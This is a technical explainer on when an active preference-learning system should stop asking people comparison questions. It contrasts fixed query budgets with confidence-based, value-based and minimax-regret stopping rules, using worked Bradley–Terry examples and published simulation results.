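# When to stop asking for preferences: fixed query budgets and confidence-based stopping

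## The query loop and the ways to end it

In active preference learning, a computer system learns what a person wants by asking preference queries. Each query shows the person two or more options, such as two paths for a robot arm or two answers from a chatbot, and the person picks the better one. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, observe that people cannot reliably put a number on how good a robot's movement was, and that even experts struggle to steer a many-jointed arm through the movement they have in mind. Comparing two movements is easier. But one comparison reveals little, so the system has to ask repeatedly, and each question takes some of the person's time and attention. A stopping rule determines, after each answer or batch of answers, whether the system asks another question.

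In robotics the aim is usually to learn a reward function, a formula that scores each possible behaviour by how much the person would like it. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of trajectories from a Fetch mobile robot, a simulated car and a simulated machine that tosses objects into baskets. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) first had the person demonstrate the task, then used queries only for what the demonstrations left vague, such as how far a robot carrying coffee should stay from people.

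Developers of language models collect comparisons in bulk. Annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt, their choices train a reward model, and the reward model guides further training of the language model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey this procedure for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Human labels are expensive, especially when they require experts, as Zhao and Jun (2026) note about medical assistance in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Some pipelines replace the annotators with a large language model, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) do in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

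A chatbot can also learn one user's preferences. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study a tutor with six teaching styles. The tutor shows the student two answers to every question and learns from the student's pick. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses a few comparisons to choose a response for one user.

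In decision support, the person wants help choosing. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) point out in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* that comparing every pair among 15 alternatives takes 105 judgments. That is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to know which alternative is best. In medicine, *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a method for asking clinicians only for the comparisons that bear on which treatment is better for the patients in question.

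### One turn of the loop

The options differ greatly across these fields, but the loop is nearly the same.

1. The system scores the queries it could ask and picks the one with the highest score.
2. The person answers.
3. The system updates its posterior, the probability distribution over what the person wants given all the answers so far.
4. The stopping rule either sends the system back to step 1 or ends the questioning.

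Ideally the system would plan the whole sequence of questions at the start, allowing for every possible sequence of answers. Bıyık and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Practical systems therefore choose greedily, picking the best single question as if it were the last. Many also choose queries in batches. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh do this because the person would otherwise have to wait for a new computation after every answer, and because several people with similar preferences can then answer in parallel. However, a stopping rule that depends on the answers can then act only between batches.

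Step 3 requires a model of how people answer, because people are not consistent. Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of the person choosing A over B depends on the gap between the two rewards through the logistic function:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

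Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding ten to both rewards leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons therefore cannot reveal the level of the rewards. Some versions multiply the gap by a noise parameter. In the tutoring study by Puech and colleagues, a small value of that parameter moves the probability of every choice toward 0.5.

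The system uses this model to update its beliefs about the person's preferences by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the current probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer just received under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a robot, the hypotheses are lists of weights (how much speed matters, how much distance from people matters) and the posterior has no simple formula, so Merker and colleagues represent it with a large sample of plausible weightings.

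### A person, two options, and answers that are right 60% of the time

A much smaller example works the same way. One person repeatedly compares the same two options, A and B. Each time, they name the option they truly prefer with probability 0.6, regardless of their earlier answers, and the system knows this probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards differ by about 0.41, so the choice is close. The answers are noisier than some real judgments. In the tutoring study, two authors separately judged which of two answers a described student would prefer. They agreed on 69.6% of 204 comparisons, about the rate expected if each was independently right 81% of the time.

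The system starts with even odds on which option the person prefers. An answer for A is 1.5 times as likely if the person prefers A as if they prefer B (0.6 against 0.4), so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5. An answer for B divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of answers for the option in front minus the number for the other. Five answers to one and 52 to 48 are both leads of 4, so they give the same probability. With a lead of m, the probability that the person prefers the option in front is 1/(1 + 1.5^−m).

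| Lead | Probability that the leading option is the preferred one | Entropy of the posterior, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how uncertain a distribution is. For two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. An answer that favors the less likely hypothesis can raise entropy by bringing the two probabilities closer together. But entropy never rises on average when each possible answer is weighted by its predicted probability, and the expected fall from one answer is the query's information gain.

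Many systems also use information gain as the score in step 1. Such a score is called an acquisition function, and Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, describes it as perhaps the most important component of the method. Another acquisition function, uncertainty sampling, picks the query whose answer the system can predict least well. Volume removal, an older choice in robotics, picks the query whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible preferences. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use a simpler method, re-ranking the alternatives after every answer and usually comparing the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative it has not yet been compared with.

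With two options there is only one possible query, so the acquisition function has nothing to select. This makes the example artificial, since Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, as is customary in their field, never ask a person about the same pair twice. It also makes the example useful here, because any difference between two ways of running it must come from the stopping rule.

### What each rule fixes and what it leaves open

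A fixed budget sets the number of queries before the first one is asked. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) give their assistant five questions to learn how a new user likes problems explained. The assistant asks about criteria, such as the level of detail, where other systems show pairs. The posterior guides the choice of each question but not the number of questions. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the loop runs until it has processed every prompt in the data set, which is effectively a fixed budget too.

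A fixed query budget does not determine how likely the system is to be wrong. Twenty answers in the two-option case might split 14 to 6, which gives the system 96% confidence, or 10 to 10, which leaves its confidence unchanged. The designer cannot predict how accurate the result will be without knowing how hard the person's choice is, which is part of what the queries are meant to find out. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) makes this point about best-arm identification, a related problem in which a learner samples several options with unknown average payoffs and has to name the best.

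With confidence-based stopping, the designer instead picks a level of remaining uncertainty, and the system asks questions until it reaches that level. With a threshold of 0.95 in the two-option case, the system stops at a lead of 8, since a lead of 7 gives only 0.945. The person may reach that lead in eight answers or in eighty. The total number of questions is therefore a random variable, and the rule itself sets no upper limit on it.

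Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also let the system stop once the chosen alternative is unlikely to fall short of the best by more than a tolerance of, say, 5%. The designer then limits the chance of a large enough shortfall instead of the chance of naming the wrong option. Without this tolerance, two nearly tied alternatives could keep a person answering questions for a long time over a choice that hardly matters.

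Authors also differ in what they mean by confidence. A posterior threshold applies to a probability calculated from the system's starting assumptions and the answers it received. The requirement in the bandit literature is stricter. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a fixed-confidence method as one that returns a wrong answer with probability no higher than a set δ on every problem in the class it is meant to cover. Zhao and Jun set a target of this second kind for language-model comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system must correctly predict the preferred response for every pair in the collection. A posterior threshold is a weaker guarantee because it limits only the error probability the system reports, which may not match its actual error rate if the system is poorly calibrated.

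*Open Problem* (2023) remarks that the fixed-budget and fixed-confidence settings seem "dual", since the first minimises error for a given number of samples and the second minimises samples for a given error. They are not perfectly symmetric, because a fixed-confidence method must establish that it has enough evidence to stop, while a fixed-budget method only has to give its best guess when the questions run out. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the fixed-budget task is no harder than the fixed-confidence one, up to logarithmic factors.

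Value-based stopping fixes the rate at which the designer is willing to trade more questions for less error. A simple version, which *Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work, adds the expected error to a constant γ for every label. With γ at 0.01, another question is worth asking only if it is expected to cut the chance of error by at least one percentage point. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a penalty in bits and stop when no query's information gain is large enough to offset it. Under either version, both the number of questions and the final error depend on the person. A few answers from someone with clear preferences may leave the system nearly certain. The system may also stop after a few answers from someone close to indifferent, while still quite unsure, because further answers would add too little information.

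### A signal and a condition

Confidence-based and value-based rules share a two-part structure. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 stopping criteria for active learning, the wider field in which a system chooses which examples a person should label, and split each criterion into a metric and a condition. The metric is a number that the system computes after each round, and the condition determines when to stop based on that number. Seven of the 13 criteria compare the metric with a threshold. The rest track it over several rounds and stop when it levels off or passes a peak.

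The split matters because rules based on the same signal can behave very differently. Two of the criteria use the system's uncertainty about the examples it has just selected. One stops the questioning when that uncertainty drops below 0.001, and the other when it has almost levelled off. If the uncertainty levels off above 0.001, because the examples are ambiguous or the model is a poor fit, only the second rule ends the questioning.

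Several stopping conditions can use the same signal. *AdaStop* (2026) gives an example from software testing, where testers label inputs to a neural network to find the ones it gets wrong. The signal is the estimated rate at which new labels reveal faults. The default condition stops the search when this rate falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of a fault. A second condition continues for a set number of labels after the rate first falls below this threshold, in case the drop was due to chance. A third waits until the upper end of a confidence interval for the rate is below the threshold, which leads to fewer premature stops but requires more labels.

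In the two-option case, the signal can be the lead and the condition can be "at least 8". Because the lead determines the posterior, this rule is equivalent to a posterior threshold of 0.95 and to stopping when entropy falls below a quarter of a bit. A run of identical answers is a different and worse signal because it ignores all the answers before the run. A fixed budget is a degenerate case of the scheme, since its signal is the number of questions asked, which doesn't depend on the person's answers.

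The stopping signal should also require few or no extra labels. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes a common approach in active learning, which is to stop when accuracy on a separate validation set no longer improves much. But the validation set itself has to be labeled, and active learning is meant to reduce labeling. Hino concludes that the decision has to rest on statistics the system can compute from what it already has. For preference queries, these statistics usually come from the posterior, so errors in the model of how people answer also affect the stopping signal.

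A system can have more than one stopping condition. The loop that Calvo Pascual and Mazurek describe ends when its error bound is low enough, when a budget runs out, or when no pair remains to compare, and it reports which of these happened along with its recommendation. The user needs to know this because a recommendation that met the bound comes with a stated error the designer chose, while one made when the budget ran out may not.

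## Setting a fixed number of queries, and why it is the usual choice

A fixed budget is the simplest stopping rule to run, and most active learning methods use one, according to *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021). Choosing the number is harder, and the designer first has to decide what to count.

### What one unit of the budget buys

In the two-option example, each unit of the budget covers one answer. Language-model developers often want more than one answer about the same pair, such as which response is more helpful and which is more honest, and these answers can differ. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, therefore count each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate query, so judging one pair on five objectives uses five queries.

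The budget is 300 labels per round for six rounds, or 1,800 in all. In each round, the language model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs and, with five objectives, 15,000 possible queries. Labeling every objective for each pair would use up the 300 labels after only 60 pairs. The system instead picks the combinations of pair and objective whose labels should change the model most, so it might ask about correctness for one pair and verbosity for another. Other reward models supplied the labels in this study, but human labels would be counted the same way. A budget of "300 comparisons" could mean 300 judgments or 1,500, depending on whether a comparison covers one objective or all five.

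Initial queries also need to be counted carefully. The method of Vu and colleagues begins with a round of random queries, which count toward the ordinary budget. In *CoAct* (2026), the system sends the M highest-scoring pairs out for labelling at each step and then adds pairs that the AI labelled itself, which don't count toward M.

A budget may also have to cover answers at different prices. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide one between preferences and ground-truth labels. Two AI models each guess a value for every item at no cost, such as how risky a social-media post is. A moderator can then say which guess looks closer, at a cost of 1, or investigate the post and establish the true value, at a higher cost ρ. The true value also reveals which guess was closer. With n_lab full labels and n_pre preferences on their own, the budget B requires

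ρ · n_lab + n_pre ≤ B

The aim is to estimate a quantity for the whole collection with as little variance as possible. Dong and colleagues proved that preferences cannot fully replace labels. When labels contain information that preferences lack, the estimate's variance grows without limit as the share of labelled items approaches zero.

Whether to buy preferences depends on their price and usefulness relative to labels. Dong and colleagues measure usefulness by how much of the relevant variation an answer explains beyond the free guesses. The best mix includes preferences if the ratio of a label's price to a preference's price is higher than the ratio of their usefulness. For example, if a label costs ten times as much as a preference and is four times as useful, some of the money should go to preferences, but the condition fails if the label is twenty times as useful.

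The designer has to estimate these quantities from a first batch of fully labelled items. Dong and colleagues used a first batch of 1,000 in a test on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. The resulting mix gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on labels, and the intervals contained the right value about as often. However, the first batch is an addition to the budget B, and the final estimate does not use it. Dong and colleagues also computed the preferences from the existing ratings, so the test does not show how often people would pick the wrong guess.

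### Working from hours, a pilot or a target error

The most direct way to set the number is to work out how many comparisons people have time for. If four teachers can each give 90 minutes and a comparison takes 40 seconds, they can make 540 comparisons, or fewer after allowing for instructions and breaks. The load on each person also matters. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, gathered data from 101 sessions in which people compared pairs of essays, mathematical proofs, drinks and other items. The median was 42 comparisons per person, with a range from 3, for people tasting cold-brew coffee, to 1,000, for PhD students hired to compare exam questions. The four teachers would make 135 each, about three times the median.

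In the two-option example, the designer can calculate the error rate for a number of queries chosen this way. If the person has patience for 25 answers and the system picks the majority answer, it will pick the wrong option 15% of the time.

A designer can use a pilot to measure how much each further answer helps. The designer asks a few people more questions than seem necessary, fits the model to the first 5 answers, the first 15, the first 25 and so on, and tests each version on answers held back from fitting. In the two-option case, the error of the majority falls from 32% after 5 answers to 21% after 15 and 15% after 25. Going from 55 to 65 lowers it by only about 1.5 percentage points. Because the gains shrink gradually, with no clear stopping point, the designer still has to decide what gain is too small to justify more questions.

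The pilot has to use the same acquisition function as the real system, because better questions make the curve fall faster. The pilot's starting data matter too. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) points out that practitioners plan the rest of the work around the performance of their first model, which depends on the examples they happened to label first.

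The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable error. Suppose the system asks n times and names the option with more answers, and each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. The number of right answers has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The majority is wrong when this number falls below n/2, which is n(p − ½) below the mean. In standard deviations, that distance is

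z = √n (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p))

For moderately large n, the number of right answers roughly follows a normal distribution, which falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. For a 5% error, the designer therefore sets z to 1.645 and solves for n:

n = z² p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

With p = 0.6, this gives 2.706 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 65 answers. The table shows approximate results for other values.

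| Chance that each answer is right | Answers for 5% error | Answers for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 270 | 540 |
| 0.60 | 65 | 130 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 30 |

Cutting the error from 5% to 1% only doubles the number of answers needed. The person's consistency matters much more, because the margin p − ½ is squared, so halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number. A designer who wants a guaranteed limit instead of an approximation can use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error by e^(−2n(p − ½)²). At p = 0.6, keeping the error below 5% then requires 150 answers.

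The formula depends on p, which the designer rarely knows. Suppose 30 of 50 pilot answers favour one option. The 95% confidence interval for p then runs from about 0.46 to 0.74. If p is 0.74, about 10 answers are enough, but if p is 0.5, no number of answers is enough. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. If someone remembers their last answer and repeats it, the repeat adds little evidence, so asking one question 65 times may give far less evidence than 65 independent answers.

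Theoretical guarantees have a similar limitation, because many cover the worst case. A budget based on such a guarantee includes enough queries for the hardest problem, even when the actual problem is easy. Zhao and Jun derived a guarantee in which the number of labels depends on the difficulty of the problem, but a designer who does not know the difficulty beforehand cannot use it to set a fixed budget.

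### Ten comparisons per essay

Designers can also borrow a number from earlier studies. A well-documented one comes from comparative judgement, a method of marking used in education. Assessors compare pairs of essays, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each essay. The assessors judge quality rather than report what they like, but the arithmetic is the same as for preferences. Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items, so 30 essays need 300 comparisons out of 435 possible pairs.

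Each comparison involves two essays, so each essay appears in about 20 of the 300. Several older guidelines use appearances per item rather than comparisons per item. One of them calls for 10 to 14 appearances per item to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is five to seven comparisons per item. Anyone who confuses the two units will collect half or twice as many comparisons as intended.

Kinnear and colleagues based their advice on two measures of reliability. Scale separation reliability estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences rather than measurement error. Split-halves reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores, each calculated from the choices of a random half of the assessors. In the 64 sessions known not to have used adaptive pair selection, ten or more comparisons per item tended to give at least 0.8 on scale separation and 0.7 on split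 halves.

However, reliability shows no clear break at ten appearances per item. Sessions with 20 to 37 appearances per item were not significantly more reliable than sessions with fewer than 20 on either measure. Kinnear and colleagues' regression predicts a split-halves reliability of only about 0.65 at 20 appearances, and each doubling adds less than 0.05. Split-halves is known to underestimate reliability, since each half uses only half the data, but the slow rise means that ten is only a reasonable convention.

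The guideline may also work less well for matters of taste. About three quarters of the sessions came from education. In three of the others, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8 in those three sessions even with more than 100 appearances per item, possibly because people like different things. A system that pools preferences from many people could have the same problem, and asking more questions would not resolve their disagreement.

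### The reasons for fixing the number

Researchers seldom explain how they chose their budgets. Margatina and Aletras surveyed active learning for language tasks and found no concrete explanations for the number of rounds or labels. Some experiments stopped after using a certain percentage of the data, others after a set number of examples. Some of the reasons authors do give apply only to experiments, not to a system in use.

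One reason to fix the number of queries is that it makes methods easier to compare. Vu and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels per round "for fair comparisons", since otherwise a method could look better just because it had asked more queries. On a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness, their method brought the largest of three language models to an average reward of 10.72. Random selection reached 9.37, and two other active methods reached about 8.6. All four used 1,800 labels and the same training procedure, so the differences in reward reflect which queries each method chose.

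Methods can also be compared fairly by how much data each needs to reach a given result. Melikidze and colleagues made this comparison too, and their method matched or beat static baselines with as little as one sixth of the annotations. A comparison at a single budget can mislead. For one language model in the study by Vu and colleagues, the reward under a rival method dropped sharply in the later rounds, so how far behind it was depended on when the experiment ended. Most active learning papers avoid this problem by plotting performance against the number of labels.

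In an experiment, asking too many questions may also take up nobody's time, because researchers usually simulate active learning on data that people have already labelled, hiding the labels and revealing each one when the system asks for it. Practitioners pay for every label and, as Margatina and Aletras note, run the process only once. A system learning one person's preferences doesn't need to match another system's number of queries.

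In deployment, the best reason to fix the number of queries is that someone has to recruit people, book their time and budget for their pay. Kinnear and colleagues describe recruiting assessors as difficult, time-consuming and expensive. Margatina and Aletras, who argue against setting stopping points by rule of thumb, concede in a footnote that in real use, querying effectively stops when the money runs out. But scheduling requires only a maximum. If the organiser books time for 65 questions and the system stops after 40, the schedule still holds, although the organiser may have promised to pay for the whole session.

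A fixed number of queries per person also gives everyone the same task, whereas sessions vary in length when the stopping rule depends on the answers. A fixed total for the whole project does not guarantee equal shares. In one study that Kinnear and colleagues cite, teachers chose how many comparisons to make, and individual totals ranged from 72 to 1,400. Even with equal numbers, some people may have to work harder. Examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, according to Margatina and Aletras, and many acquisition functions select those examples.

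Another argument for a fixed number is that thresholds are hard to set, both in experiments and in deployment. Ishibashi and Hino (2020), in *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds*, observe that the right threshold may not be known in advance. In a 2021 paper, they add that labelling cost and prediction error have different units, so users cannot easily weigh one against the other. To get around this, they calculate a limit on how much the latest label could have changed the expected error, then divide it by the same limit for the first label. This puts the threshold between 0 and 1 on any data set. In their experiments, users could choose it without regard to the data set as long as the learning model stayed the same.

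The difficulty is smaller for preference queries between a few options, because the posterior gives a probability of being wrong. A threshold of 0.95 can therefore be interpreted before the first question, while a budget of 65 queries can be interpreted only once someone has supplied a value for p.

In comparative judgement, the usual reliability statistic is scale separation reliability. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, report the criticism that this statistic can't be used to decide when to stop while judging is under way, so organisers have to fix the budget beforehand. They object that a static target of ten comparisons per script doesn't let the work end early if the assessors quickly agree.

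Organisers could recalculate scale separation reliability after every batch, but it may not become accurate early enough to help them decide when to stop. One simulation study cited by Kinnear and colleagues recommends at least 41 appearances per item for an accurate value, about twice what Kinnear and colleagues' own guideline provides, though fewer may be enough when there are many items or large differences between them. The statistic also comes out too high when the system chooses pairs adaptively. These are good reasons not to use it to decide when to stop, but other measures are available. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose one that uses the posterior to compare the spread of the items' estimated scores with the remaining uncertainty about them. In their simulations, it rose as the ranking became more accurate.

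### Easy cases and hard cases

The main objection to a fixed budget is that the same number cannot suit both easy and hard cases. Ishibashi and Hino point out that designers rarely know in advance how many labels will be enough, so the system tends to collect too many or too few. In the two-option example, a budget of 65 answers suits a person who names their true preference 60% of the time. Someone who names it 70% of the time needs only about 15 answers for the same error, and the other 50 mostly waste their time. If someone names it only 55% of the time, the majority after 65 answers is wrong about 21% of the time, four times the error the designer intended.

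Some answers are useless even when the budget fits the person. Once 33 of the 65 answers favour one option, the rest cannot change the majority. With p = 0.6, this happens after about 55 answers on average.

A fixed total can still be divided unevenly. Suppose the system can collect 130 answers in total from two people, one who answers correctly 70% of the time and another who does so 55% of the time. Collecting 65 from each leaves almost no chance of error for the first person and a 21% chance for the second. Collecting 35 from the first and 95 from the second raises the first person's error to just under 1% and lowers the second's to about 16%. Vu and colleagues' system similarly moves labels toward the objectives on which the language model still seems to be wrong. The gain in this example is modest, since 16% is still far above the target, and the system would have to use some of its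 early answers to find out whose answers are less reliable.

The designer can also treat the number of queries as provisional. Ishibashi and Hino note that if people knew a system still had much room for improvement when its budget ran out, they could argue for increasing it. If the system's confidence is only 0.7 when the budget runs out, the designer can ask another batch of queries or tell the user that the recommendation is uncertain. This helps with hard cases, but easy cases still use the full budget when fewer queries would have been enough.

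A fixed budget does have an advantage when the person has no preference between A and B. Their answers are then random, and asking more questions won't reveal a preference, but the session still ends after 65. A rule that can stop earlier gives the same protection if it is capped at 65 questions, and people with clear preferences don't have to answer them all.

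## Setting a confidence threshold

Before setting a confidence threshold, the designer has to decide what the system should be confident about. It could be the person's full preferences, their future answers, which option is best, or only whether the chosen option is good enough. This decision can change the number of questions far more than raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99.

### What to be confident about

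A system that needs a complete picture of someone's preferences can stop asking when it is nearly certain of the preference parameters. For *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result was described by six measures, including life years gained per donor and miles travelled. The system estimated how much weight each person gave to each measure, and stopped when the estimate was within 0.05 of the true weights, assuming the person answered consistently. Among people who did not quit, this took 39.8 queries on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

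Everyone then answered ten random queries as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% without the pairs that people had said were too close to call. A tolerance of 0.05 on the weights therefore does not mean a 5% error rate. Predictions can still be wrong because some test pairs are close, people answer inconsistently, and a weighted sum may not describe their preferences exactly.

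Zilberstein and colleagues wanted accurate weights so they could later evaluate allocation policies that nobody had designed yet. Accurate weights still apply to a new set of options, unlike a guarantee about the best of the current options.

If the system only has to predict certain answers, it can ignore any parameters that don't affect them. The simplest measure is the entropy of the next answer, but this includes uncertainty from the person's own inconsistency. In the two-option example, where the person names their true preference 60% of the time, the entropy never falls below 0.97 bits, even when their true preference is certain, so a threshold of 0.9 bits would never end the questioning. Information gain avoids this because it leaves out the uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known exactly.

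A system that has to pick one option can stop asking once the probability that its pick is the best is high enough, such as 0.95 in the two-option example. Or it can stop once the loss, meaning how much worse the pick might be than the best option, is small enough.

### A near-tie

The difference between these measures is largest when two options are almost equally good. Suppose that in the two-option example the person's reliability is now unknown, so the system has to estimate from their answers how often they would choose A. They prefer A if they would choose it more than half the time. Suppose also that the designer considers an option acceptable if the person would choose it at least 45% of the time.

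The formula for a fixed budget also works here. To show that A is acceptable, the observed share must be 1.645 standard errors above 0.45 rather than above 0.5. The table shows roughly how many answers each condition requires at 95% confidence, if the observed share matches the true one.

| How often the person chooses the option they prefer | To know this share to within 5 points | To identify the preferred option | To identify an acceptable option |
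|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 380 | 6,800 | 190 |
| 0.60 | 370 | 65 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 320 | 15 | 10 |

Finding the preferred option takes about 6,800 answers for the person at 0.51, who would hardly mind getting the other one. Allowing a small loss reduces the number to 190. A threshold on the share itself requires more than 300 answers from everyone, including the person at 0.70, whose preference is clear after about 15. The entropy of the next answer doesn't help either, because it stays close to 1 bit for the person at 0.51 no matter how many questions the system asks.

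### A limit on the chance of a large loss

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek apply a tolerance of this kind to choices among many alternatives. In their method, called ALEC, the person states how many times better one alternative is than another. Each judgment, on a logarithmic scale, equals the true difference plus a random error. ALEC fits a log-weight x to every alternative by least squares and then checks whether any rival could be much better than the current leader. For a leader k and a rival i, it computes

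t = (x_k − x_i − ln(1 − ε)) / (s√R)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable relative loss. A tolerance of 5% adds 0.051 to the leader's advantage. The estimated size of the errors is s, and R depends on how directly the comparisons connect the two alternatives. R is 1 if the only link is one direct comparison and 4 if the only link is a chain of four comparisons. R is smaller when several routes connect the same two alternatives.

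A Student's t distribution converts t into the posterior probability that the rival is better than the leader by more than the tolerance ε. Summing these probabilities over all rivals gives β_ε, an upper bound on the chance that the leader falls short of the best alternative by more than ε. The system stops when β_ε is at most a chosen risk α.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the bound with seven drinks, no tolerance and a risk of 10%. After six comparisons, water leads, and one direct comparison puts it ahead of coffee by 0.69 on the log scale. With an assumed error of 0.3, coffee has a 7.4% chance of being better. Water leads milk by twice as much, but only through a chain of four comparisons, which doubles the standard error, so milk also has a 7.4% chance. The chances for all six rivals add up to 0.353. Comparing water directly with tea lowers the sum to 0.143, and comparing water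 with beer lowers it to 0.049. This is below the 10% risk, so the system stops after eight of the 21 possible judgments.

Early on, there are too few answers to estimate s from their disagreements, so the rule needs a starting assumption about noise. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend a prior error of 0.6, meaning a typical judgment is off by a factor of about 1.8. This prior has the same weight as two comparisons beyond the minimum needed to link all the alternatives. As more answers arrive, their disagreements affect the estimate more and the prior affects it less.

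The recommended settings are a tolerance of 5%, a risk of 10% and a cap of 2n extra comparisons after the first n, where n is the number of alternatives. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated each case in the table 1,000 times, with random true weights and three levels of noise. The last column covers only runs that stopped because of the bound.

| Alternatives | Actual error in judgments | Mean extra comparisons (cap) | Runs stopped by the bound | Losses above 5% in those runs |
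|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 (22) | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 (22) | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 (22) | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 (30) | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 (30) | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 (30) | 28% | 9.5% |

The rule cut the extra comparisons by 11% to 36%, or the total including the first n by 8% to 24%. The rate of losses above the tolerance stayed below the nominal 10% in every case, although the 95% interval for the highest rate reaches 13.5%. With 15 alternatives and the noisiest judgments, 72% of runs reached the cap without meeting the bound, so the 10% limit doesn't apply to them.

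The noise prior matters a great deal. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek lowered it from 0.6 to 0.3, the system stopped earlier, but with the noisiest judgments the rate of excessive losses rose to between 17.1% and 17.7%. In their calibration experiments, the bound was cautious when the model was right and the system knew the noise level, but a wrong model or an optimistic prior could raise the error rate. Rounding judgments to the nine-point scale that people normally use made little difference in the two cases tested. The study had no human participants, and its simulations left out fatigue, anchoring and order effects.

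The saving also looks smaller next to a well-chosen fixed budget. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared the rule with fixed budgets that used at least as many questions on average. With the recommended prior, the rule found the best alternative significantly more often in one of six cases, and the fixed budgets did so in none. In these simulations, the rule hardly changes the average accuracy for a given number of questions, and its main benefit is that a run stopped by the bound has a stated limit on its risk.

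A stricter guarantee is possible but rarely usable. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek proved that a leader that beats every rival by a wide enough margin would also win if the person judged every pair, provided the person's judgments are consistent enough. With 11 or more alternatives, no more than 0.2% of the leaders that had won all their direct comparisons met this condition. Yet across all the main simulations, between 82.7% and 96.1% of these undefeated leaders also won on the full set of judgments.

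### Worst-case regret

A worst-case guarantee becomes more practical if the system asks the questions that reduce the worst case and accepts a small possible loss. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) developed this approach for product configuration and similar problems. The system keeps every utility function (a formula that scores each option for the person) that is consistent with the answers so far, and has no posterior to make some more likely than others.

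The maximum regret of an option is the most the person could lose by taking it instead of another option, under any utility function still in the set. The system recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret, and that lowest value is the minimax regret. In *RIGA* (2023), the system asks questions until minimax regret falls below a tolerance δ. Setting δ to zero guarantees that the system recommends the person's preferred option.

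Suppose someone is choosing between two flats with scores out of ten. Flat A scores 8 for quiet and 4 for location, and flat B scores 5 and 6. If quiet has weight w and location has weight 1 − w, A is better than B by 5w − 2 points. When w could be anything from 0 to 1, choosing A could lose up to 2 points and choosing B up to 3, so the system recommends A, with a minimax regret of 2. If an answer about another pair of flats then shows that w is at least 0.3, A can lose at most half a point. With a tolerance of half a point, the system stops asking, although w could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. A threshold on the uncertainty in w would require many more questions, which could improve the choice by at most half a point.

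Boutilier and colleagues argue that finding the best option may not be worth the extra effort, because a near-optimal decision often needs only a fraction of the information. Preferences about unavailable options don't matter for the decision. The opposite is true in the heart-transplant case, where the available policies may change and the system needs weights it can reuse.

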